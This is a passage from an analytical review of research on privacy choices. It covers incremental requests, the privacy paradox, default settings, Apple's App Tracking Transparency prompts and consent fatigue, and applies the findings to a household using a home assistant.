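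A company would probably gain more from asking again than these averages suggest, because it rarely asks people whether they want to take back access. If the second study had let people offer more but not less, the 18 increases would have remained without the 10 decreases, and the average rise would have been about 3.3 items instead of 2.5.

### Sign-up forms and choices made in stages

Ilany-Tzur and Fink (2020), in *A digital foot-in-the-door*, ran an experiment on a sign-up form with an international digital banking startup. They varied whether the questions became steadily more intrusive and whether the form had several pages or one. People disclosed more when the questions became steadily more intrusive and when the form had several pages, and both features also made them more likely to become active users. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Foot-in-the-door Mechanisms for Increasing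 Information Disclosure Online*, tested the same features with a financial technology company and in a Facebook community for university alumni, and found that both features increased disclosure.

In these studies, real companies and communities asked for real data, so the results are better evidence of ordinary behavior than students' hypothetical sales are. They don't establish whether the effect is a problem, since someone who wants a bank account may be glad that a clear, well-ordered form kept them from giving up halfway.

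A form with several pages could also increase disclosure by hiding the later questions. A person who sees every question on one page can decide whether the account is worth answering them all. With several pages, they may reach the most intrusive question only after ten minutes of typing, when leaving would waste that effort. A household can similarly reach an arrangement it would have refused at the start, though over years instead of minutes. Researchers could test how much this matters by listing on the first page everything the form will ask for. If the several-page version still led to more disclosure, hiding the later questions could not be the whole explanation.

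Households also make choices that set the terms for later ones. In *Choice Architecture, Framing, and Cascaded Privacy Choices* (2019), Idris Adjerid, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein study decisions in which people first choose their privacy settings and then decide what to disclose under them. They found that a company's framing of the settings can change which ones people choose. For example, when Ben sets up Alexa, he might choose how long it keeps recordings, and decide much later what to say in front of it. If the wording of the setup screen led him to choose long storage, it would affect the privacy of those later conversations, and he might no longer remember the setting when he had them.

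### Starting with the most intrusive question

Some experiments seem to contradict this. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2011), in *The Impact of Relative Standards on the Propensity to Disclose*, varied the order of questions in a survey. People were more likely to reveal sensitive information when the questions went from most to least intrusive than when they went from least to most. People judge later questions against the opening ones, so a moderately intrusive question seems milder after a very intrusive one than after a series of harmless ones.

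The result favors starting with the most intrusive question, but the effect changed when the researchers made people think about privacy at the outset, and when they had them consider how intrusive a different set of questions was. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) found that people told a computer more about themselves when its questions moved gradually from casual to intimate, and when it first offered information about itself. In *Examining the factors that influence the voluntary disclosure of information by consumers*, Themistocleous (2016) tested 27 versions of a questionnaire that combined question order with other features. Some combinations increased disclosure, while others led people to withhold information.

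The sign-up and survey experiments also differ in what they compared. Ilany-Tzur and Fink compared an ascending order with a non-ascending one, which was not necessarily descending. A more important difference is that people who dislike a question on a sign-up form may abandon the form, while survey takers can often skip the question and continue.

Suppose people are asked three questions, one mild, one moderate and one intrusive. The survey experiments suggest that starting with the intrusive one would make them more willing to answer each question they reach.

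| | Mild question first | Intrusive question first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of answering the mild question, if reached | 90% | 95% |
| Chance of answering the moderate question, if reached | 70% | 80% |
| Chance of answering the intrusive question, if reached | 30% | 40% |
| Average answers when people can skip questions | 1.90 | 2.15 |
| Average answers when the first refusal ends the session | 1.72 | 1.02 |

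Starting with the intrusive question yields more answers when people can skip, but far fewer when a refusal ends the session, because 60% of people leave immediately. The two sets of findings could therefore both be right, but this difference can't fully explain them. In the example, 30% of people answer all three questions when the intrusive one comes first, compared with 19% when it comes last, yet Ilany-Tzur and Fink found that an ascending order also produced more active users. Some users may have continued because of the effort they had already put in.

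A home assistant has features of both situations. A customer who dislikes a speaker's data requirements can choose not to buy it, so the company has good reason to ask for little at first. After buying it, the customer can refuse a camera and still use the speaker to set timers. The company might then do better to ask for the camera first and, if the customer refuses, ask for something smaller.

Psychologists call that tactic the door-in-the-face technique. *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, explains it by reciprocity. The person asking appears to concede something by reducing the request, so the other person feels obliged to concede something too. When researchers approached 410 people on a German campus, they got almost the same pattern of results as the original American study had 45 years earlier. But the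 effect is small. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* reports that the technique has a correlation of 0.14 with saying yes and 0.08 with doing what was asked.

Dillard and colleagues found that the door-in-the-face technique worked only when the second request followed soon after the first, while the length of the delay made no difference to the foot-in-the-door effect. If a household refuses a camera in March, the refusal is unlikely to make it more willing to link a calendar in October. Small requests that lead to larger ones are therefore the more plausible route to wide access to data over the life of a device.

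### From short experiments to years at home

Delays of days or weeks are still much shorter than the years over which a household adds features. Most of these experiments also involve only two requests, so they don't show whether the tenth request has as much effect as the second, or whether people become annoyed and start refusing. Fleming and colleagues think two requests are too few to produce digital resignation. If resignation develops at home, experiments like theirs would not detect it.

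The participants mostly disclosed facts they already knew. A student selling an opinion on abortion knows exactly what will become public. Someone who connects a door lock agrees to share a stream of records that don't exist yet, and what those records reveal will depend on what else the assistant can access. That makes the decision harder and may make people more likely to say yes out of habit rather than judgment. But a household also has time between requests to notice problems, talk to friends and read the news, which could make it more cautious.

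The researchers also didn't set out to study decisions that affect other people, like those Ben makes for his mother, Maria. Fleming and colleagues' first study came closest, in a step they included only to make a later part of the procedure convincing. Between two decisions about selling their own answers, the students chose how many of a stranger's answers to sell, believing that the stranger would receive any reward. They sold an average of 37.2, close to the 38.7 of their own that they had sold in the first decision. Ben might be more careful because he knows Maria and would have to face her if she objected, but he might also assume that she wouldn't mind.

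A company that makes home assistants could test the effect directly. It could randomly choose some households to receive a series of small requests for data over a year, leave others alone, and then ask all of them for access to their email. If the first group agreed more often, the reason might be the earlier requests or the useful features that came with them. To separate the two, the company could give a third group similar features that needed no additional data. Any difference between that group and the first would then be due to having shared data before, not to having found the assistant more useful.

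## Studies comparing privacy concern with behaviour

The students studied by Fleming and colleagues offered to sell more answers even though they worried as much as before, which is a small example of the privacy paradox. Other researchers have found the same gap between concern and behaviour in shops, on websites and across a university campus. Many owners of home assistants also worry about the devices but keep using them. Whether their continued use amounts to consent depends on why people act against their stated concerns.

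### How researchers measure the gap

*The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) describes a study from 2000 in which an animated sales assistant helped people shop online and asked them many personal questions that had little to do with the purchase. Participants had signed a form allowing the sale of their data to an anonymous buyer. Most gave away enough in one session to build a fairly revealing profile, although the researchers had expected people who worried more about privacy to reveal less. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) cites this among several studies in which people with high and low privacy concern disclosed the same amount.

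Spyros Kokolakis's review *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (2015) traces the term "privacy paradox" to Brown in 2001 and to a 2007 article by Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne. Norberg and her co-authors found that people disclosed more than they had said they would. This comparison is closer than most because intention and action concern the same information. Someone who reveals her income after saying she wouldn't has plainly departed from her plan, which is less clear when someone calls privacy important and then tells a shop her birthday.

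Many studies make the looser comparison. In a 2005 survey by Alessandro Acquisti and Jens Grossklags, nearly 90% of participants said they were moderately or very concerned about privacy. Of those most concerned about companies collecting details such as their name and address, 87.5% had signed up for a loyalty card with their real details. This apparent contradiction doesn't show that concern made no difference, because we would also need to know how many unconcerned people had signed up. If all of them had, concern would have deterred one in eight of the worried people.

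Reviewers find mixed results. Solove notes that Kokolakis cites more than ten studies from 2008 to 2014 that challenge the privacy paradox. *Are You Willing to Self-Disclose for Science?* cites meta-analytic work, which pools the results of many studies, suggesting that concern is related to people's willingness to protect themselves. A weak relationship would be compatible with the gap between concern and behaviour. If the correlation between concern and protective behaviour were 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 56% of the more worried half of the population would be in the more careful half, compared with 44% of the less worried half. Many worried people would still be among the less careful.

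### DVDs, pizza and gift cards

Other researchers have tested whether people will pay more for privacy. In a German experiment that Solove describes, participants could buy a DVD from either of two almost identical online stores. One charged a euro less but asked for the customer's date of birth and monthly income. The other asked for year of birth and favorite color. Although 95% of the participants said they were interested in protecting their data, nearly all of them chose the cheaper store. Cofone adds that when the prices were equal, people showed no preference between the stores, so the lower price can't be the whole explanation.

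In 2014, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began a project that offered Bitcoin to all 4,494 of its undergraduates. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) used the project to study the students' privacy choices. The researchers offered some students pizza in exchange for their friends' email addresses, and this small reward sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. A classmate's email address is probably not much of a secret, but it wasn't the students' own data. The students resemble Ben, who gets a useful feature by linking an inbox that contains his mother Maria's appointments.

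The students also had to choose a digital wallet for the currency, and 3,108 did so, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). The researchers varied the order of the wallets, which affected the students' choices, often against their stated privacy preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information about privacy protection also made them less likely to avoid surveillance. The journal version, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), concludes that telling people more about the trade-offs doesn't stop them from going against their own preferences.

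If the position of a wallet on a list can change which one people choose, it is hard to tell from that choice how much they value privacy. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) studied this problem in *What Is Privacy Worth?* Their assistants stood outside two women's clothing stores in a mall near Pittsburgh and offered shoppers a gift card for completing a survey. One card was worth $10 and anonymous, and the other was worth $12 but would let the researchers link purchases to the shopper's name. Some women received one of the cards and could swap it for the other, while the rest chose between the two.

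| How the shopper met the choice | Share who ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Held the anonymous card, could swap | 52.1% |
| Chose freely, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Chose freely, identified card described first | 26.7% |
| Held the identified card, could swap | 9.7% |

All these women faced the same two outcomes, and they could swap by dropping one card into a bin and taking another. Those who started with the anonymous card were five times as likely to end up with it as those who would have had to give up $2 to get it. The effect of the order of description was weaker and could more easily be due to chance. Confusion is unlikely to explain the results, because when the researchers offered a fifth group a $12 card that was also anonymous, 95.7% took it.

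We can use these figures to estimate how many shoppers had a firm preference, if we assume that none of them simply wanted whichever card she did not hold. About 10% would have chosen anonymity whichever card they started with, about 48% would have chosen the extra $2, and the remaining 42% would have kept whichever card the assistant gave them. The choice therefore revealed a preference between privacy and $2 for more than half of the women, but for the others it mainly reflected the card they started with.

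Economists call the least a person would take to give something up "willingness to accept", and the most a person would spend to get it "willingness to pay". Acquisti and his co-authors estimate that willingness to accept was 5.47 times willingness to pay for privacy, compared with an average of 2.92 for ordinary goods. The exact ratio depends on the simplifying assumption that every woman in the study valued her privacy at either nothing or $2. It is more certain that people want more money to give up privacy than they would pay to get it, so no single price from such a study can measure what privacy is worth to them.

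### Competing explanations

The simplest explanation is that people weigh the benefits of a service against the loss of privacy, which researchers call the privacy calculus. Solove quotes the law professor James Cooper, who argues that surveys show only that privacy, like most things, has value, and that regulators need to know what people will trade it for. Most people would say they value free time, and going to work doesn't contradict that. Similarly, someone can dislike email scanning and sensibly decide that avoiding it isn't worth the money. In a study of Gmail by Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler, people rated automated scanning of their email at 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35% would pay for a version without it. The median amount among those willing to pay was $15 a year.

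The calculus probably describes many of the shoppers who took the extra $2. It explains less well the behaviour of the 42% whose choice depended on the card they held. It also fits poorly with a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, cited by Cofone, in which 81% of Americans said the risks of data collection outweighed the benefits. If they meant it, they had not weighed the two and found sharing worthwhile.

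Present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes immediately, could explain why people act against such a judgment. Suppose Ben counts anything in the future at half its value, and a new Alexa feature would bring him a benefit of 1 immediately and a harm of 1.5 later. If he decides a week in advance, both lie in the future, so he compares 0.5 with 0.75 and plans to refuse. When the request appears on his phone, the benefit is immediate, so he compares 1 with 0.75 and accepts. His plan to refuse was sincere, and he may plan to refuse the next request too.

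Cofone argues that uncertainty can produce the same pattern. Someone who doesn't know how likely a harm is may reasonably discount it, and may reverse a choice as its timing changes without giving in to temptation. The two explanations predict different behavior from people who understand their own situation. Those who expect to be tempted will want to commit in advance, as a gambler does by leaving credit cards at home, while those who are uncertain will want to keep their options open until they learn more.

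Cofone offered 357 Americans a choice between a $5 Starbucks voucher and a $7 one that involved having their name and favorite drink published on a website. Participants could choose immediately or wait a week to learn more about the website, and all the vouchers arrived at the same time. One group lost $1 from the value of each voucher if they waited, and another lost $1 if they chose immediately.

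| | Chose privacy immediately | Chose disclosure immediately | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting cost $1 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding immediately cost $1 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

The penalty for deciding immediately cut the share who locked in privacy by 60%. The penalty for waiting cut the share who waited by 34%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Cofone concludes that people value flexibility more than commitment, and that uncertainty therefore drives their decisions more than temptation does.

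The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. In the group where 61% waited, waiting also earned them an extra dollar, so many may have wanted the money. Only 17 people gave up a dollar to wait and only 12 gave one up to lock in privacy, a difference that would arise by chance about 30% of the time. If we also count those who chose disclosure, 39% gave up a dollar to decide immediately, perhaps because they didn't want to deal with another email. The experiment doesn't support present bias either, since few people paid to restrict their later choices, although people who don't notice their own present bias wouldn't pay to guard against it.

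A broader explanation is that people lack information about privacy. Solove cites a survey in which 62% of Americans wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy could not share their information without permission. Chris Hoofnagle and Jennifer Urban found that people who seemed relaxed about privacy tended to believe in legal protections that did not exist. When these people learned the truth, they made choices closer to those of the people most protective of privacy.

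Yet information often changes behavior only a little. In a 2011 experiment, shoppers who could see how well each online store protected privacy paid an average of $15.88 for a vibrator, 4% more than the $15.26 paid by shoppers who saw no such information. *Are You Willing to Self-Disclose for Science?* also found that prompting students to think about privacy had little or no effect on what they disclosed. These results and the MIT study are evidence against the idea that a better notice would close the gap between concern and behavior. Missing information could still be the cause, because a notice can describe what a company collects without explaining the consequences. Ben could read all of Amazon's policy and still not foresee what the hall light and the clinic's email would reveal together.

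People may also share data because they have no good alternative. Acquisti and his co-authors point out that some services require people to sign in through a social network that tracks them. Kirsten Martin found in an experiment that people were less willing to deal with a partner who had used a privacy-invading advertising network, even when doing so would have paid more. So at least some people act on their concern when they know about the violation and have an alternative. But a lack of alternatives can't explain the choices of the German DVD buyers, who could easily have used another store.

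### Resignation

In 2019, the communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow described digital resignation, in which people dislike having their data collected but have given up on protecting it. They argued that companies encourage this resignation.

Solove considers this a rational response. He cites an estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that reading every relevant privacy notice would take a person about 201 hours a year, or more than half an hour a day. People would also have to change settings, opt out and ask companies what data they hold. Any one of these tasks looks easy, so a person who skips it seems not to care about privacy. Solove, a privacy expert, admits that he gave up trying to stop unwanted mail-order catalogs because more kept coming.

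Eszter Hargittai and Alice Marwick interviewed young people who knew about many of the risks of sharing data online but believed that privacy violations were inevitable and that they couldn't opt out. Christian Hoffmann, Christoph Lutz and Giulia Ranzini suggest that people with weak internet skills develop "privacy cynicism" to cope with feeling powerless. Solove thinks skill makes little difference, because even an expert can't fully manage their own privacy.

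The interviews show that people feel resigned, but not how much of their behavior resignation explains. Some people may say that resistance is useless because that sounds better than admitting they did not bother. In the gift-card experiment, protection was easy and effective, so resignation should have mattered less than usual, yet nine in ten of the women holding the identified card kept it. Some may have reasoned that their bank and the store already knew what they bought, so one anonymous card would change little.

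Acquisti and his co-authors suggest a possible cycle in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less, accept offers for their data more readily, and then feel they have even less privacy. If this is right, each expansion of a home assistant's access to data could make the next one easier to accept, without anyone coming to approve of it. The researchers' experiment tested only a single choice, so it doesn't show that this cycle occurs.

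### Solove's case against the paradox

Solove argues that people's stated privacy concerns and their behaviour don't contradict each other, because surveys ask how much they value privacy in general, while experiments record how they judge a risk in one particular setting. Someone might sell her address to a retailer for a dollar because she expects nothing worse than catalogs, but refuse to give it to a stalker at any price. Neither decision shows how much she values privacy overall. Even when she chooses to share her data, she may also value other people's privacy or her right to choose. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* similarly challenges models that treat privacy only as secrecy, since people can also care about what happens when a company sells their data to others.

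Some behavior follows the risks closely. In Zeynep Tufekci's study of social media profiles, many people listed their religion and sexual orientation, but the odds of listing a phone number were three times as high for men as for women, who had more reason to fear unwanted calls. Solove also suggests that the German DVD buyers disclosed their income for little in return because European law limited what the stores could do with it.

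Other findings fit his account less well. In the 2011 shopping experiment, people paid about the same premium for privacy when buying batteries as when buying a vibrator, although the vibrator is the far more sensitive purchase. Someone judging risk carefully would have paid more to keep it private. When the women at the mall explained why they had chosen the anonymous card, many said they didn't want anyone tracking them, and only one mentioned safety. Moving a card from one hand to the other also doesn't change the risk. Many of these decisions seem to have involved too little assessment of risk for the term "risk decisions" to fit them well.

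His objection is strong against experiments that compare people's answers to a general question about privacy with their response to a one-euro discount. It is weaker against Norberg, Horne and Horne, who compared intentions and actions for the same kinds of information. Participants in that study departed from their own specific plans, which still needs explaining.

Solove is right, however, that one choice can't reveal how much a person values privacy in general, and the gift cards show this better than his own examples do. For the same reason, critics of home assistants can't conclude that Ben objects to linking his calendar because he told a survey that he cares about privacy. His agreement to link it may be sound. But a company can't treat that agreement as evidence that he would also agree to a camera, or to the use of his calendar and camera together.

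### Continued use of a home assistant

Suppose Ben says he dislikes Amazon keeping his recordings, but three years later he still uses Alexa and hasn't changed the setting. Under each explanation, his inaction means something different, and he would respond differently if his circumstances changed.

| Why Ben carries on | What his continued use shows | What he would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| He has weighed the costs and benefits | Agreement, as far as he understands the costs | Keep the recordings on after a full explanation |
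| Present bias | Agreement at the moment of asking, against his own plan | Choose stricter settings if they start next month |
| Missing information | Acceptance of something other than what is happening | Change the setting once he grasps the consequences |
| No good alternative | Only that he prefers Alexa to going without it | Switch if a similar product collected less |
| Resignation | Very little about what he wants | Act if he trusted that one simple control would work |

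Only the first row comes close to meaningful consent, and only if his understanding is good enough. The evidence doesn't show whether most users belong in that row, but it suggests that many don't fit firmly in any of them. Like the shoppers who kept whichever card they were holding, they may have no settled view about recordings and would have left the opposite setting alone too. For them, three years of use is about as much evidence of consent as one day.

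Continued use is better evidence that a person accepts data collection when they have recently looked at what the assistant collects and could turn collection off without losing anything else. If Ben reviews his recordings, deletes some and leaves storage on, we have good reason to think he accepts storage. But if turning storage off also stops Alexa from recognizing Maria's voice, he may be leaving it on only so that her music will play.

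Maria talks to the speaker every day, so Amazon's records would show her as a regular user. But she didn't choose the settings and can't easily change them, and if her memory is failing, she may not remember that there is anything to object to.

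## Evidence on default settings and repeated consent prompts

People with no settled view about a setting tend to leave it unchanged. A company can therefore gain access to data by turning a feature on by default and letting people opt out. It can also keep asking for permission until people answer without thinking. Researchers have studied both approaches, mainly on websites and phones.

### Opting in and opting out

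Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked 277 members of an online panel whether they would accept invitations to more health surveys. Some saw an empty box labelled "Notify me about more health surveys", and 48.2% ticked it. Others saw an empty box labelled "Do NOT notify me", and 96.3% left it empty, which counted as agreeing to be contacted.

These two boxes differ in both wording and default, so the researchers showed other people the same boxes already ticked. Agreement was 73.8% with the first label and 69.2% with the second. Changing only the default therefore moved agreement by about 26 percentage points, and changing only the wording by about 22.

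In a second experiment, 235 people answered the question with "yes" and "no" buttons. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the experiment with 1,920 Americans and got very different results.

| Question and answer selected in advance | Agreed to contact, 2002 | Agreed to contact, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Notify me", yes selected | 89.2% | 93.1% |
| "Notify me", nothing selected | 88.5% | 93.4% |
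| "Notify me", no selected | 59.9% | 88.6% |
| "Do NOT notify me", no selected | 76.9% | 27.6% |
| "Do NOT notify me", nothing selected | 70.8% | 25.3% |
| "Do NOT notify me", yes selected | 44.2% | 33.6% |

In the original 2002 study, preselecting refusal reduced agreement by about 30 percentage points. Each group had only about 39 people, so chance could have exaggerated the effect. In the 2023 replication, the default made almost no difference overall, but the wording made a very large difference.

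In the replication, about 92% answered yes to "Notify me", but 71% answered yes to "Do NOT notify me". Chandrashekar and colleagues also offered 966 of the participants information about organ donation. Only 25% said yes to receiving it, and only 35% said yes to not receiving it. People seem to have responded to the subject of the question and overlooked the "not", which is more likely than the word making them lose interest in surveys. If so, the recorded answer was often the opposite of what they meant.

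The same team had more success replicating a 2003 experiment on organ donation. In the original, 82% of people agreed to be donors when that was the default, and 42% when it was not. In the replication, the figures were 73.5% and 62.5%, so the default still had an effect, but it was 11 percentage points instead of 40.

### The dispute over the size of the effect

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, large for a change that leaves every option open. But the results varied widely, and ten of the 58 showed no significant effect, while in two the default backfired. Effects were stronger in decisions about buying products and services,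 the setting closest to a home assistant.

Averages like this can mislead if researchers publish their successes but not their failures, a problem known as publication bias. In 2022, this problem became central to a dispute about nudges, which change how options are presented but not the options themselves. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues had pooled 447 effects of nudges of all kinds and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalyzed the data and put the average at 0.04.

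That title overstates their results for defaults. Defaults are "structure" interventions, a category whose average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12 after the correction, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. Maier and colleagues describe the evidence for this category as undecided. They also accept that some nudges may work even if the average effect is close to zero.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero average depends on the statistical models' assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the estimates are positive, this assumption implies that many negative results went unpublished. But the same pattern would appear without unpublished failures if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. The data can't show which explanation is right. Under Maier and colleagues' own model, the nudges that work in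 the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26.

Jachimowicz and colleagues also checked for publication bias and concluded that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. They advise caution because one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much. The organ-donation replication is better evidence because its analysis was fixed in advance and its sample was large. It suggests that defaults do influence people, though often by less than the classic studies implied.

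The effect of a default depends partly on how much time people have to decide. White and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments for *The Limits of Defaults* and found that defaults mattered more when people had to decide quickly, and had little or no effect when people had longer to think. A default is therefore likely to have more influence when a request interrupts someone cooking dinner than when it waits until later in the evening.

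### Three reasons people keep a default

The simplest explanation for why default settings persist is inertia, since nothing prompts people to change them. If that is the whole cause, people who prefer a different setting should switch when given a single easy button.

People may also take the default as a recommendation. This influence should weaken if they distrust the company, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which it did.

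Reference dependence means that people judge options as gains or losses relative to what they already have. Losses usually weigh more than equal gains. If personalized suggestions are on from the first day, turning them off feels like losing something, whereas a person who never had them may see little reason to turn them on. In the gift-card experiment at the mall, the women tended to keep whichever card they were holding, which fits this account.

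Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how much each study's default looked like a recommendation, how much it looked like the existing state of affairs, and how much effort switching took. Defaults had larger effects in studies that scored higher on either of the first two measures. The effort of switching made no detectable difference, but few of the experiments made switching very laborious, as a settings menu four levels deep can.

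The causes matter for consent because they need different remedies. A reminder might overcome inertia, but it would do little for a person who trusts the company's choice and has never considered whether the company benefits from it. Someone who has accepted a recommendation at least has a reason to keep the setting, but whether that reason is good depends on whose interests the default serves.

Companies can also work against a default they dislike. *Why Not Privacy by Default?*, by the legal scholar Lauren Willis, examines the assumption that people with weak preferences will keep whatever default they are given. A business that loses money when people keep a default has a strong incentive to make changing it easy and attractive. People may therefore be less likely to keep protective defaults than defaults that serve the company.

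### Apple's App Tracking Transparency

Apple's introduction of App Tracking Transparency (ATT) in April 2021 was a very large test of a protective default. Until then, apps could track people across other companies' apps and websites for advertising unless those people opted out. Under ATT, an app must show a prompt and get permission before it can use the iPhone's advertising identifier. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, describe this as effectively a shift from opt-out to opt-in. People can also stop all apps from asking.

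Adjust, a company that measures advertising for app makers, publishes figures on how many people agree to tracking when shown Apple's ATT prompt. IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall* reports Adjust's figures as 16% in May 2021 and 25% in the 2022 edition of Adjust's report. Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates* (2025) puts the share at 34% in the second quarter of 2023 and 35% two years later, and its *Mobile app trends* (2026) puts it at 38% in the first quarter of 2026.

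Most people who see the prompt therefore still refuse. Before 2021, not opting out of tracking was poor evidence that someone would agree to it if asked.

Adjust attributes the rise since then to better prompts and greater familiarity with data sharing. But the published rate can also rise without more people accepting tracking, because it leaves out people who have blocked all requests. If 30 of 100 iPhone owners allow tracking and 70 refuse, the rate is 30%. If 20 of those who refuse then block all future requests, the rate rises to 37.5% (30 out of 80), although nobody has changed their mind. The figures also cover different apps and users each year, so they can't show whether repeated requests wore anyone down.

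AppsFlyer, a competitor of Adjust, found higher rates of just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany, according to IT Brief UK. The two companies count different apps and may count responses differently. Adjust's own rates for 2025 range from 14% for education apps to 50% for sports games, and from 27% in Australia to 50% in Brazil. A single percentage therefore can't measure how willing people in general are to share data.

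ATT changed the wording of the request as well as the default, because Apple wrote most of the prompt. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 adults in the United States and Britain either the ATT prompt or the one Apple uses for personalized advertising in its own apps. The ATT version lowered agreement by 12.4 percentage points. If the same difference held on real phones, Apple's friendlier wording for its own apps would raise agreement from 38% to about half, and many people would still refuse.

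Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, objected to this difference. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) lists the features the authority thought steered people toward refusing, including a warning hand, the word "tracking" and the order of the buttons. Apple rejected the authority's assessment but agreed in August 2026 to change the prompt. App makers will have up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, instead of a sentence or two. An app may show Apple's prompt again after 12 months if the person has already agreed in the app's own consent notice. *En Europe, Apple sera un peu moins alarmiste sur ces apps* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that the new version will come with iOS 27.2 and be mandatory in five European countries.

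The authority says it wants people to make a free and informed decision and isn't trying to raise the number who agree. That aim is sensible but difficult to measure. One button has to come first, and every description of advertising makes it sound either more or less attractive. A change in the opt-in rate won't show by itself whether the old prompt frightened people or the new one reassures them too much.

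### Not noticing, not understanding and giving in

Asking people directly avoids some of the problems with defaults, but an answer to a permission prompt can still fail to express consent. The person may not notice what the prompt is about, may not understand it, or may understand it but agree because refusing is too much trouble.

Early Android phones showed users a list of everything an app would be able to access before they installed it. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users for *Android Permissions* and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, only 17% paid attention to the list. Google has since replaced the list with prompts that appear while people use an app, so the figure describes a design that most phones no longer have.

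People can pay less attention to a prompt as they get used to seeing it. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they viewed warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repeated viewing and recovered only partly between days. The researchers then followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their own phones. Participants became much less likely to heed warnings about risky permissions, but the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

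Habituation differs from consent fatigue, in which people pay less attention to consent requests because there are too many of them. A person could habituate to one familiar warning that appears once a day, or tire of twenty requests that all look different. Changing a prompt's color may reduce habituation, but answering the prompt still takes as much work.

Comprehension was even worse than attention in the Android study. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. Newer prompts haven't solved this. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, a 2021 paper by Bingyu Shen and colleagues, found that 6.1% of users could accurately work out the scope of a group of permissions from the information their phone gave them. The two studies asked different questions, so comparing their figures can't show whether comprehension improved, but in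 both, most users didn't fully understand what they were allowing.

Giving in is easiest to see in cookie notices, which ask website visitors to accept tracking. *Studying GDPR Consent Notices in the Field* (Christine Utz and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors were more likely to respond to a notice at the lower left of the screen than elsewhere. More accepted tracking when they had a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighting the accept button or ticking boxes in advance also had a large effect on people's choices. When the notice listed the choices with nothing ticked, fewer than one visitor in a thousand allowed everything.

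That last figure doesn't mean that 99.9% of people objected to tracking, since many visitors ignored the notice altogether and ticking several boxes takes effort. Acceptance rates can depend on how tedious it is to accept or refuse.

People can also agree out of habit, without considering the question. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell tested consent dialogs on about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Even these users, who presumably cared about privacy more than most, tended to click "accept" when a dialog resembled a software license agreement. Böhme and Köpsell attribute this to years of exposure to such agreements. Critics of home assistants fear a similar normalization, although the study shows only that clicking had become automatic, not that users had come to approve of what they were accepting.

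A company's records show the same "yes" whether or not a person noticed the request, understood it or wanted to agree. To tell these cases apart, researchers could ask people a few minutes later whether they had seen a request, what it allowed and whether they had wanted to agree. If half had noticed it, 40% of those had understood it and 70% of those had wanted to agree, only 14% would have met all three conditions. If everyone had noticed the request and the other rates stayed the same, the figure would still be only 28%.

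### Fewer and better-timed prompts

Other researchers reply that these failures come from badly designed prompts and that good ones can work. The largest body of evidence comes from web browsers. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million security warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome. People continued past only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious and deceptive sites and about a quarter of Chrome's, but they continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates. People don't simply dismiss every warning, and their response evidently depends a great deal on the warning's design and subject.

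The timing of a privacy notice can also affect how much of it people remember. For *The Impact of Timing on the Salience of Smartphone App Privacy Notices* (2015), Rebecca Balebako and colleagues showed people a quiz app's privacy notice at different moments. People remembered more of the notice when it appeared while they were using the app than when they saw it in the app store.

People also seem to respond to whether a request makes sense. In a study published in 2021, Weicheng Cao and colleagues followed 1,719 Android users in ten countries and regions for 30 days. Users were more than twice as likely to deny a permission request they had not expected as one they had expected. This is some of the best evidence that people use judgment when they grant access, because someone answering automatically would treat both kinds of request alike.

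The same study found that users denied requests about half as often when the app gave an explanation. They may have learned that the app had a good reason, or any explanation may have reassured them, as irrelevant information seemed to do in the MIT wallet study. Researchers could test this by comparing good explanations with empty ones. If both reduced refusals equally, the 4,000 characters that German app makers will soon have for explanations might persuade users more than they inform them.

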